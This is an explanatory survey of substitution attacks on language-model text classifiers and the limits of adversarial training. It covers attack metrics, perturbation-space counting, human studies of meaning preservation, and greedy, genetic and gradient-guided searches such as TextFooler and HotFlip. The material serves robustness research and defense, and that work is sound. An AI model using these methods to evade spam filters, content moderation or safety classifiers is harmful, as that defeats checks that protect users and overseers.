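# Word and character substitution attacks on LLM classifiers, and the limits of adversarial training

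## What text classifiers, substitution attacks and adversarial training are

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. An LLM classifier does this with a language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of language from a large body of text. These classifiers are often highly accurate on ordinary text, but changing one or two words, or a single letter, can change the label even though a human reader would still choose the original one. A substitution attack makes such changes on purpose. The usual defense is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked texts with their correct labels.

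LLM classifiers mostly run inside larger systems, where users don't see them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for practitioners, lists spam flagging, content moderation, checks on whether a generated reply is safe to display, and reranking, where a model scores retrieved documents so that a search system can put the most relevant first. Reward models also belong to this group. They score another language model's answers during its training, and the developer trains that model to get higher scores.

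The attacks are older than language models. In January 2004, at the MIT Spam Conference, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a spam email so that another filter would let it through. The same year, Nilesh Dalvi and others noted that spammers could defeat linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, by inserting "good words". Spammers also misspell words to get past filters. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) contrasts this practice with attacks on image classifiers, which rarely occur outside research. Most of the theory, however, came from research on images. From 2014, Christian Szegedy and others showed that tiny changes to a picture could fool deep neural networks, and the mathematics of adversarial training grew out of that work. It fits text imperfectly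 because words, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

### From a film review to a label

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses the review "Perfect performance by the actor" to introduce its software for attacking text models. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model, labels the review positive with 99% probability.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens. These are often whole words, and each of the five words in this review is common enough to be a single token. The tokeniser splits rarer words into pieces. For example, the toxic-comment classifier in *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization* (2023) uses BERT's tokeniser, which splits complex words into subwords. The tokeniser also adds a special classification token before the text.

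The base version of BERT then converts each token into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. Each of its twelve layers updates every token's vector with information from the surrounding tokens. After the last layer, the classification token's vector represents the whole review.

A classification head turns that vector into a label. The head is a matrix with one row of weights per label, here two rows of 768 numbers. Multiplying the review's vector by each row gives one score per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025) gives the whole step as

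$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^T)$$

where $C$ is the vector of the classification token, $W$ the matrix and $Z$ the list of probabilities. Only the gap between the scores matters. If the positive score exceeds the negative one by about 4.6, the positive label gets 99%. The classifier outputs whichever label has the highest probability.

### Trained heads and prompted models

A new classification head can't yet classify film reviews, so developers fine-tune the pretrained model, which means they continue training it, head included, on labelled examples. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this with models that normally generate text in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Such a model ends in an unembedding matrix, which scores every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token. The researchers replaced this matrix with a classification head and trained each model for three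 passes over 20,000 labelled examples. Even their smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, then sorted spam from ordinary email with at least 98% accuracy.

The alternative is to put the task in the prompt without changing the model. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, place the text between two pieces of instruction and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the label names as the next token. The attacker may edit only the text in the middle. Since this also yields one score per label, the same attack works on both forms of classifier. Against a prompted Llama 2-Chat with 7 billion parameters, their attack succeeded on 95% of film-review sentences, with an average of about two and a half character edits.

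Prompted classifiers depend on in-context learning, a language model's ability to carry out a task from a description or examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A prompt for sentiment classification might contain four reviews with labels, followed by a fifth without one. The model was trained to predict the next token, and the most probable continuation of this pattern is a label for the fifth review. The labelled examples are called demonstrations, and they affect the model only while they are in the prompt. A developer can therefore change a prompted classifier by rewriting a paragraph, whereas changing a trained head requires another training run. An in-context defence changes the prompt, or the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, without changing the weights.

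### What makes an edit adversarial

Changing one word in the review above, so that it reads "Spotless performance by the actor", makes the BERT classifier label it negative with a probability that rounds to 100%. A single typo can also change the label. Pruthi and colleagues took the positive review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" and swapped two neighbouring letters to make "beuatiful", which changed the predicted label to negative. Dropping the "o" from "downbeat" had the same effect.

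In both cases the true label stays the same and the classifier's prediction changes. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines an altered text $X'$ as an adversarial example if $F(X') \neq y^*$, where $F$ is the classifier and $y^*$ is the correct label of the original text. This definition assumes that $y^*$ is still correct after the edit, which only human readers can determine.

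*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms and that produced the "spotless" example. Human judges labelled 100 attacked film reviews and their originals in shuffled order, and the labels agreed in 92% of cases. Some of the remaining 8% is probably ordinary disagreement between readers, but some must come from edits that changed what the review meant. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite an evaluation of another word-level attack in which 56.5% of the attacked texts had changed in meaning. When a change in meaning also changes the correct label, the attack makes the classifier look weaker than it is.

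Whether a substitution preserves the correct label depends on the task. Changing "kid" to "girl" would rarely affect the sentiment of a review. But in textual entailment, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, Jin and colleagues point out that the same change can make the original label wrong, because "a kid is running" does not imply "a girl is running."

### What the attacker may change and what the attacker sees

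A robustness test must specify which edits are allowed. For each position that the attacker may alter, Yang and colleagues define a substitution set, which contains the original word and its allowed replacements. The set for "perfect" might contain "perfect", "spotless" and "flawless". The perturbation space consists of all the texts that can be made by choosing one word from the set at each position, so its size is the product of the set sizes. An edit budget shrinks this space by limiting how many positions may differ from the original.

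Character attacks follow the same scheme, but the edits are counted differently from paper to paper. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" takes two edits by this measure, but Pruthi and colleagues count a swap of two neighbouring letters as one. A one-edit limit therefore allows this misspelling under their count but not under the Levenshtein distance.

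Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in each embedding would raise or lower the model's error. In a black-box attack, they use only the model's outputs. Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the model's design nor its training data, but who can submit any text and receive a label with its confidence score. Attackers often get less information than this in practice. Someone testing a deployed spam filter, for example, may learn only whether the message arrived.

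### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly, and after an attack on all of them it still labels 30 correctly. The attack overturned 60 of the 90 correct labels, so the attack success rate is 60/90, or 67%. Robust accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier still gets right under attack, here 30/100, or 30%.

The attack success rate leaves out the ten texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Howe and colleagues insist on this because otherwise a failure to understand the task would look like a failure to resist the attack. However, the exclusion can make a poor classifier look robust. One that labels 40 texts correctly before the attack and 30 after it has an attack success rate of 25%, much lower than the other classifier's 67%, yet both are right equally often under attack. This matters for hard tasks, such as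 one that Howe and colleagues built from people's judgements of which of two answers is less harmful, where the smallest model's accuracy was as low as 59% before any attack. Robust accuracy avoids this problem, but it mixes ordinary mistakes with those that the attacker caused.

Published success rates may also use a different definition. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9% to a robust accuracy of 13.6%, which is an attack success rate of 85% by the definition above. But where they state a "success rate", they divide the number of wrong predictions by the number of adversarial examples, so they also count texts the classifier got wrong before the attack. In the example of 100 texts, this would give 70% instead of 67%.

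Measured robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for variants that fool the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues measure worst-case accuracy, counting a text as correct only if the classifier labels every allowed variant correctly. For one-character edits, they could try every variant, and BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. For two-character edits, they kept the most damaging single edit and then searched for a second. This search can miss a harmful combination, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

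### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The worst case is also the basis of adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formulation, for images. Written for a set of training texts it becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in \Omega(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, about 110 million numbers in the base version of BERT, and $n$ is the number of training texts. The $i$-th text is $x_i$ and its correct label is $y_i$. $\Omega(x_i)$ is the perturbation space of that text, and $x'$ is any text in it, including the unedited original. $L$ is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label.

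For each training text, the maximum is the largest loss among the allowed variants. The sum and the division by $n$ average these losses over all the texts. The goal of training is to find the weights $\theta$ that minimize this average. Ordinary training is the special case in which every perturbation space contains only the original text.

In the film review example, the classifier assigns 99% to the correct label for "Perfect performance by the actor". The loss is about 0.01, so ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" lowers the correct label's probability to less than 0.5% and raises the loss above 5.3. If "spotless" is in the substitution set, adversarial training uses this larger loss to update the weights.

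Mądry and colleagues stress that if the largest loss for a text is close to zero, no allowed edit of that text can fool the model. The largest loss is difficult to find, so developers approximate it with an inner attack, a search for a harmful variant that they run inside the training loop. Developers have some reason to trust this search for images. Mądry and colleagues followed the gradient upwards from 100,000 random points around a picture and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, which suggests that they had come close to the largest one. Even so, their network for small colour photographs was right only 46% of the time under the strongest attacks they tried. Text does not allow the same search, because a small step away from one word's embedding seldom lands on another's.

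Developers of LLM classifiers usually start from a pretrained model, in which case adversarial training is called adversarial fine-tuning. At best, it protects against edits within the perturbation space in the formula, but a real attacker may choose edits outside it. Researchers therefore group attacks into families by the kind of edit, such as synonym swaps or character noise, and test a defence on a held-out attack, a family not used to build the defence. An adaptive attack is a harder test because its designer knows the defence and targets its weak points. A defence may survive all these tests and still fail against an edit that nobody tried. Certified robustness rules out such failures among the allowed edits with a proof that none of them changes the label, though some of these proofs hold only with a stated probability.

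## How many substitutions a text allows

Adversarial training needs the allowed variant of a text with the largest loss. The surest way to find it would be to run the classifier on every text in the perturbation space. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates such a space with the sentence "I like to eat lunch in this cafe". Six of its eight words have replacements. "Like" can become "fancy", "love" or "adore", "cafe" also has three replacements, and "eat", "lunch", "in" and "this" have two each. Each word can also stay unchanged, so the space contains 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,296 texts.

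### Counting word substitutions

Suppose a text has $L$ words, each word has $k$ alternatives besides the original, and the attacker may change at most $R$ words. To change exactly $r$ words, the attacker chooses $r$ of the $L$ positions, for which there are $\binom{L}{r}$ possibilities, and then one of $k$ alternatives at each, which gives $k^r$ combinations. Adding up the cases from no change to $R$ changes gives

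$$N = \sum_{r=0}^{R} \binom{L}{r} k^r$$

If the attacker may change every word, the sum equals $(1+k)^L$, the product of $L$ substitution sets with $k+1$ words each.

A 20-word sentence with five alternatives per word is a realistic example. The film-review sentences that Yang and colleagues attacked average 20 words, and the attack could choose from at most five synonyms per position. With no limit on the number of changes, a sentence like the one in the example has $6^{20}$ variants, or about 3.7 × 10^15. A classifier that processes 1,000 texts per second would need about 116,000 years to label them all. With at most three changes, there are 1 + 100 + 4,750 + 142,500 = 147,351 variants, which the same classifier could label in about two and a half minutes.

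That is fast enough to test one sentence but not to train a model. Across 20,000 training texts, the three-change limit allows about 2.9 billion variants, and a single pass over them would take 34 days of computing. Training also changes the model's weights at every step, so the losses from an earlier step are soon out of date. Longer texts have many more variants. The full-length film reviews in the same experiments average 215 words, and a review of that length has about 205 million variants with five alternatives per word and at most three changes.

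### Character edits and free tokens

The formula also works for characters. In a text of 100 characters, with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, each character has 26 alternatives. One replacement allows 2,601 texts, including the original. Two allow 3.3 million and three allow 2.8 billion, so three typos in one short message give almost as many variants as three word swaps in each of 20,000 reviews combined. The Levenshtein distance also permits insertions and deletions, which allow up to 2,727 more variants with a single edit and so roughly double the attacker's choices for each edit.

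The number of possible texts is largest when an attacker can add tokens freely, as spammers did when they padded emails with "good words". Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form $50{,}000^{10}$ sequences, about 10^47. Checking them all at a billion texts per second would take about 3 × 10^30 years. This count does not depend on the length of the original text or on how many synonyms its words have.

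### Where the replacements come from

Attackers take replacements from three main sources. The simplest is a synonym table such as WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. An attack called PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) uses WordNet but ignores which sense a word has in the text. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists only "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend", but PWWS also allows "urge" and "advocate", which belong to another sense. In 4,140 news texts that fooled a topic classifier after PWWS altered them, only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong one. Software determined the senses, so this split is approximate.

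Another source of substitutes is a table of word vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, including opposites such as "good" and "bad". Researchers therefore adjust the vectors to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart, a step called counter-fitting. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when both point the same way. TextFooler takes its candidates from the 50 nearest words and requires a similarity of at least 0.5. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), a method for certifying robustness, requires 0.8, which gives smaller sets of substitutes.

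Attackers can also hide a word and use a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to fill gaps in text, to generate replacements. BERT-Attack uses 48 candidates per position, and a similar attack, BAE, uses 50. The candidates fit the context but aren't necessarily synonyms of the original word. For example, "great" and "terrible" both fit in "the film was ...".

Chiang and Lee generated 30 candidates per word with each of these last two methods. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 words with the nearest vectors were WordNet synonyms in the right sense, compared with 0.08 of the 30 words BERT proposed to fill the gap. Most of the rest were neither synonyms in another sense nor other forms of the same word. However, this standard is stricter than many tasks require. "Restaurant" is not a synonym of "cafe", but exchanging them rarely changes whether a review is positive.

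If attackers kept to strict synonyms, short texts would have few variants. At 0.22 synonyms per word, a 20-word sentence has about four synonyms, and if each belongs to a different word, an attacker can choose among only 2^4 = 16 texts. On the same assumption, a 215-word review would have about 47 synonyms and 2^47, or about 1.4 × 10^14, possible texts. These figures extrapolate from one collection of news texts, but they show why long documents have many variants even when substitutions must preserve meaning.

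### Constraints on meaning and grammar

In practice, attackers start with many candidate substitutions and filter them automatically. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of constraint. An attacked text may have to keep its meaning, remain grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or look unmodified to a reader. The paper's example is Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, while replacing "Shall I" with "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning but looks suspicious.

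The usual filter for meaning is a minimum cosine similarity, either between two words or between two sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole sentences. Chiang and Lee found that word similarity reliably removed opposites and random words but barely separated synonyms in the right sense from those in a wrong sense. It scored 0.627 on a measure where they put chance at 0.5 and a perfect score at 1. Other forms of the same word were often closer than true synonyms, so a stricter threshold favours ungrammatical swaps such as "recommends" for "recommend". Sentence embeddings were even less useful, because replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

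Grammar checkers miss many of these errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, had found no mistakes, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds for TextFooler, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar check. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word threshold had the largest effect. With only the other two filters, the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts. Most of TextFooler's success therefore depended on swaps that the stricter filters exclude, but readers accept some of those swaps, so the lower rates may understate how vulnerable BERT is.

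Even if filtering leaves only one alternative per word, a 20-word text still has 2^20 variants, about a million, when any number of words can change. If at most three words can change, it has 1,351.

### Whether the correct label survives

Automatic filters can't guarantee that the original label is still correct after a substitution. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling" to "a story pompous enough", and BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative. The attack counts as a success, but many readers would agree with BERT's new label.

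Whether substitutions seem to preserve a text's meaning depends partly on what researchers ask people. Jin and colleagues had two judges rate whether an attacked sentence was similar to the original. Morris and colleagues object that people call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. They highlighted the changes and asked whether these preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten crowd workers judged each text, with 100 texts for each combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's changes scored 3.28 on average, and those of an older attack, which evolves texts through repeated mutation and selection, scored 2.70. Both averages are below 4, or "agree".

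In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked workers to rate individual swaps, each shown in a window of 11 words. On a scale from 1 to 7, only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5, the value for "somewhat agree". Since most attacks change several words, the researchers then estimated how many attacked texts contain only acceptable swaps. If 24% of swaps are acceptable and the swaps are independent, this is true of about 6% of texts with two swaps and 1.4% of texts with three. Averaging over the number of words that each attack changed, they concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

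However, a changed meaning does not always change the label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested the label directly. Their 378 participants judged film and business reviews of up to 50 words, drawn from over 3,000 original and attacked texts, without seeing the two versions side by side. They gave the correct sentiment to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the attacked texts. Four attacks appear in both studies:

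| Attack | Source of replacements | Swaps that keep the meaning, in Hauser and colleagues | Attacked texts that readers label correctly, in Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word vectors | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 3% | 55.4% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order, but their percentages differ widely. Readers rejected three quarters of TextFooler's swaps as changes of meaning, yet they labelled its texts almost as accurately as the originals. For sentiment, the estimate of 96% to 99% is therefore far too high as a measure of how often the label becomes wrong. Readers labelled BAE's texts with only 55.4% accuracy, however, which is close to guessing between two labels. BAE also had the highest sentence-similarity threshold (0.936) of the four attacks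 in Hauser and colleagues, which is further evidence that this filter does not preserve meaning.

Other evaluations are more favourable to the attacks. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), three judges classified each attacked text, with replacement words taken from the same source that PWWS uses. They scored 94% on long film reviews and 91% on textual entailment. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), crowd workers were only 2% less accurate on attacked film reviews than on the originals. Length probably explains part of the difference, since a long review contains many other clues to its sentiment, but it can't explain the entailment result, because those texts are short.

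Allowing fewer substitutions does not guarantee that a text keeps its original meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and how often readers chose the correct label, although texts with more changes were harder to understand. A single substitution can change the sentiment of a text if it replaces the word that carries it. If "pompous" is in the substitution set for "powerful", adversarial training teaches the model to label "a pompous story" as positive.

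Attacks that keep the meaning do exist, though. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed words in film reviews under strict instructions to preserve the meaning and sound natural. They fooled the classifier about half the time, after an average of only 10.9 queries to the model.

### Why a gradient step does not lead to a word

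The number of variants alone does not make text difficult to search. Pictures have far more variants, and attackers can still find harmful ones quickly. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 255. If each may change by up to 8 in either direction, it can take up to 17 values, and the picture has about 10^3,780 variants. The search is quick because the allowed pictures fill a small, almost continuous region around the original, often called a ball, so a small step along the gradient produces another valid picture. If the step leaves the ball, the attacker moves the values back to the nearest allowed ones.

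Word embeddings are isolated points, and BERT has about 30,000 of them. A small step from the embedding of "perfect" along the gradient usually ends at a vector that belongs to no token, so the attacker cannot enter it as text. Rounding to the nearest token will probably give "perfect" again, and a longer step may end near an unrelated word.

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes the space of texts as neither continuous nor convex. In a convex region, every point on the line between two allowed points is also allowed. The space of texts isn't convex because the point halfway between the vectors for "perfect" and "spotless", for example, probably represents no word. Researchers can enclose the vectors of a substitution set in a ball, a box or a convex hull, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. Gradient-based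 search works inside such a region, but the worst point it finds may not correspond to any text.

Alternatively, an attacker can use the gradient only to compare real words. Let $C$ be the classifier's score for a wrong label, $v$ the embeddings of the original text and $v'$ those of an edited one. The gradient gives the estimate

$$C(v') \approx C(v) + \nabla C(v) \cdot (v' - v)$$

In this estimate, each swap adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the other swaps. The attacker can therefore calculate the best swap at each position and make the $R$ swaps with the largest gains, without trying any combinations. However, the estimate's error grows roughly with the square of the distance between $v$ and $v'$, and Lei and colleagues point out that even synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart.

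### How hard it is to find the worst substitution

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best substitution under an edit budget is NP-hard, even for some classifiers with a convex score function. A fast method that always found the best substitution would also give a fast way to solve many other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof shows this for subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

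Yang and colleagues place the problem of finding any adversarial text in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, in this case by running the classifier once. Proving that no adversarial text exists belongs to the complementary class, coNP. A single counterexample disproves the claim, but a proof may have to cover every candidate text. Finding the adversarial text with the fewest changes is NP-hard, and counting all adversarial texts is #P-hard, which is thought to be harder still.

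These results apply when the budget can grow with the text. For a fixed budget of $r$ changes, Yang and colleagues show that trying every variant takes only polynomial time. If a text has $n$ words and the largest substitution set has $v$ members, including the original word, the number of variants is at most

$$\binom{n}{r} v^r$$

For a 20-word text with sets of six words and up to three changes, the bound is 246,240. The exact count is 147,351; the bound is higher because it counts texts with fewer than three changes more than once. For a fixed $r$, the bound grows roughly as $n^r$, so when $r$ is 3, doubling the length of a text multiplies the number of texts to check by about eight.

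A check that runs in polynomial time can still be slow. In tests of BERT, proving that no combination of up to three swaps changed the label took an average of 21 seconds for a sentence from a film review, but 6,448 seconds (nearly two hours) for a full-length review. Yang and colleagues did not report results for four swaps on the full-length reviews because the check took too long.

An attacker may also settle for a good set of substitutions instead of the best one. Greedy search builds such a set one substitution at a time. Lei and colleagues prove that it reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score is submodular, meaning that a substitution never helps more after other substitutions than it would have before them. They prove submodularity only for two simplified kinds of neural network, so the guarantee does not cover BERT. Even where the guarantee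 holds, 63% of the best score may not be enough to change the label.

An attacker needs only one variant of a text that the classifier mislabels. Many texts have such variants, but they make up a small share of each text's possible variants. Yang and colleagues fooled BERT on 89.9% of 1,000 full-length film reviews. They also drew 5,000 random variants of each review, with up to a quarter of the words changed. For 90.66% of the reviews, BERT labelled more than 90% of these variants correctly. Even if BERT mislabelled only 1% of the 147,351 variants of a 20-word sentence, that would be 1,474 variants, and an attacker picking at random would need about 100 tries on average to find one.

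## How an attacker finds a substitution that works

An attacker needs only one variant that the classifier mislabels, so the defender has to get every variant right. If a classifier mislabels one variant in 100,000 and its errors are independent, the chance that it labels all 147,351 variants of the 20-word sentence correctly is about 23%. That chance falls further as the number of variants grows.

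In practice, a classifier that misclassifies one variant tends to misclassify others that share the same harmful replacement, so some sentences have many harmful variants and others have none. This also lets the attacker guide the search. If one replacement lowers the classifier's confidence, other variants that contain it are good candidates, and the attacker can ignore most of the rest.

### Ranking words and replacing them greedily

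Most words in a text have little effect on its label. TextFooler therefore starts by looking for the few that matter. It deletes one word at a time and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives this importance score as

$$I(w_i) = f_\theta(x)_y - f_\theta(x \setminus w_i)_y$$

where $f_\theta(x)_y$ is the probability of the correct label $y$ for the text $x$, and $x \setminus w_i$ is the text without the word $w_i$. If a review gets 99% for "positive" and only 70% once "perfect" is missing, "perfect" has a score of 0.29. When the deletion alone changes the label, Jin and colleagues also add the amount by which the new label's probability rose.

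The attack then works down the ranking, skipping function words such as "the" and "when". At each word it tries the allowed replacements. If any of them changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word. It never revises an earlier choice.

For the 20-word sentence, the ranking takes 20 queries. Testing five replacements for each of three words adds 15, for a total of 35 queries instead of 147,351. Each additional word in the text adds only one query, so a 215-word review needs 215 + 15 = 230 queries under the same limits, although it has about 205 million variants.

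Real attacks need more queries because they consider more candidates. On film-review sentences averaging 20 words, TextFooler made 166 queries per text and changed about one word in six, which cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. Fake-news articles averaging 885 words took 4,403 queries each, or about five per word.

Most of this efficiency comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still labelled 68.3% of the film-review sentences correctly. On news topics, its accuracy was 80.8% with randomly picked words and 12.5% with ranked ones.

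However, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEP-Attack* that deleting a word changes the context of all the others, so the resulting score may not reflect the effect of replacing it with a synonym. Their attack allows for this by first changing more words than the limit permits. It then restores original words one by one, each time choosing the one that helps the classifier least, until the text is within the limit.

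*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the same greedy approach but takes its replacements from a masked language model. It reports a higher success rate than earlier attacks, with fewer changed words. Some of that advantage may come from changing what the texts mean, since readers correctly labeled fewer of BERT-Attack's texts than of TextFooler's.

### When greedy search is close to the best attack

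Because a greedy search adds one change at a time, it can miss two swaps that work only in combination. Submodularity, the condition behind the guarantee of Lei and colleagues, limits this loss. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for a wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in $S$. This function is submodular if, for every set $S$ contained in a larger set $T$ and every position $i$ outside $T$,

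$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\geq\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)$$

The guarantee follows from this inequality in a few steps. Suppose the attacker may change $R$ words, and compare the greedy search with the best possible choice of $R$ positions. Adding all of those positions to the ones already chosen would close the remaining gap to the best score. Under submodularity, at least one of them must close $1/R$ of the gap by itself. The greedy search picks the position with the largest gain, so it closes at least that much. After $R$ steps, the remaining share of the gap is at most

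$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right)^R < \frac{1}{e}$$

This gives the bound of $1 - 1/e$, or about 63% of the best possible gain. With three changes, the guarantee is slightly better, at 19/27 or about 70%. If the best three swaps would raise the wrong label's score by 6 points, a greedy search raises it by at least 4.2 points. That changes the label if the score has to rise by 4 points, but may not if it has to rise by 5.

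This guarantee holds only if the search tests every remaining position before each change. For the 20-word sentence, that takes at least 100 + 95 + 90 = 285 queries. TextFooler avoids most of these queries by ranking the words only once, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two classes of model:

- **A simplified convolutional network.** This network applies filters to windows of neighbouring words, keeps each filter's strongest response and adds up the results. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and the attacker may use only replacements that never lower a filter's response. The network also has no softmax and no dropout, which is the random switching-off of units. Returns diminish because only the strongest response counts, so a second window with the same response adds nothing.
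- **A recurrent network with a one-number memory.** This network reads the words in order and updates a single number after each one. The weights on the memory and the output must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, which means that it rises more and more slowly.

Practical classifiers rarely meet these conditions. Even the recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 memory units instead of one. In BERT, two swaps that are harmless alone can change the label together, so the evidence that greedy search works well on it is experimental.

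### Genetic search

A genetic search can find combinations that a greedy one misses, because it develops many altered texts at once. Moustafa Alzantot and others introduced such an attack in 2018. It starts with copies of the text, each with a different random substitution. The classifier scores them, and the texts that come closest to a wrong label are the most likely to become parents. Each new text combines the words of two parents, taking the word at each position from one or the other, and then receives another random substitution. The process repeats until a text changes the label or the attacker gives up.

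The drawback is the number of queries. A population of 60 texts needs at least 1,200 queries over 20 generations, compared with 35 for the greedy search in the example above.

In published results, the genetic attack's broader search did not make it more successful. Jin and colleagues list a 97.0% success rate for the genetic attack on a recurrent classifier of film reviews, with 14.7% of the words changed. TextFooler reached 99.7% and changed only 5.1%. The gap in success rates was wider on textual entailment, with 70.0% for the genetic attack and 95.8% for TextFooler. The two attacks also filter their candidates differently, so the search method may not explain the whole difference.

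### Gradient guidance

An attacker with the model's weights can use the gradient to compare many swaps at once. For a single swap of token $a$ for token $b$ at position $i$, the gradient estimate given earlier, applied to the loss $L$, becomes

$$L(x_{a \to b}) - L(x) \;\approx\; (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L(x)$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the two tokens, and $\nabla_{e_i} L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. Suppose each embedding has two numbers instead of 768, with $e_a = (0.2, 0.5)$ and $e_b = (0.6, 0.1)$, and the gradient is $(3, -1)$. Then $e_b - e_a = (0.4, -0.4)$, and the estimated increase in loss is $0.4 \times 3 + (-0.4) \times (-1) = 1.6$.

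A single forward and backward pass through the model gives the gradients at all positions. Scoring each swap then takes only one such multiplication. An attacker could rank the 100 single swaps in the 20-word example this way, or all 600,000 swaps if any of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens can go in any position. HotFlip, which Javid Ebrahimi and others published in 2017, introduced this approach to text and used it mainly to change characters.

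The estimate can be badly wrong, partly because the loss is nearly flat when the classifier is confident. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in the film review moved the gap between the positive and negative scores by about 9.9 points, from 4.6 to below −5.3, and raised the loss from about 0.01 to more than 5.3. But at 99% confidence, the loss changes by only about 0.01 for each point of that gap. Even if the estimate captured the change in the gap exactly, it would predict an increase in loss of only 0.1.

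This error shrinks all the estimates at one text by the same factor, so the swaps stay in the same order. Other errors do change the order, especially when synonyms lie far apart or swaps influence each other. Lei and colleagues also note that common activation functions such as ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, have kinks where the slope changes abruptly.

Lei and colleagues compared three searches on a convolutional classifier. One relied on the gradient estimate alone. Another was a greedy search that tested each swap on the classifier. Their own method used the size of the gradient to pick five words at a time, and then tested combinations of replacements for those words. The table gives the attack success rates when each search could change up to 20% of the words:

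| Task | Gradient estimate alone | Greedy search | Gradient picks the words, classifier tests the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-news detection | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam filtering | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Business reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

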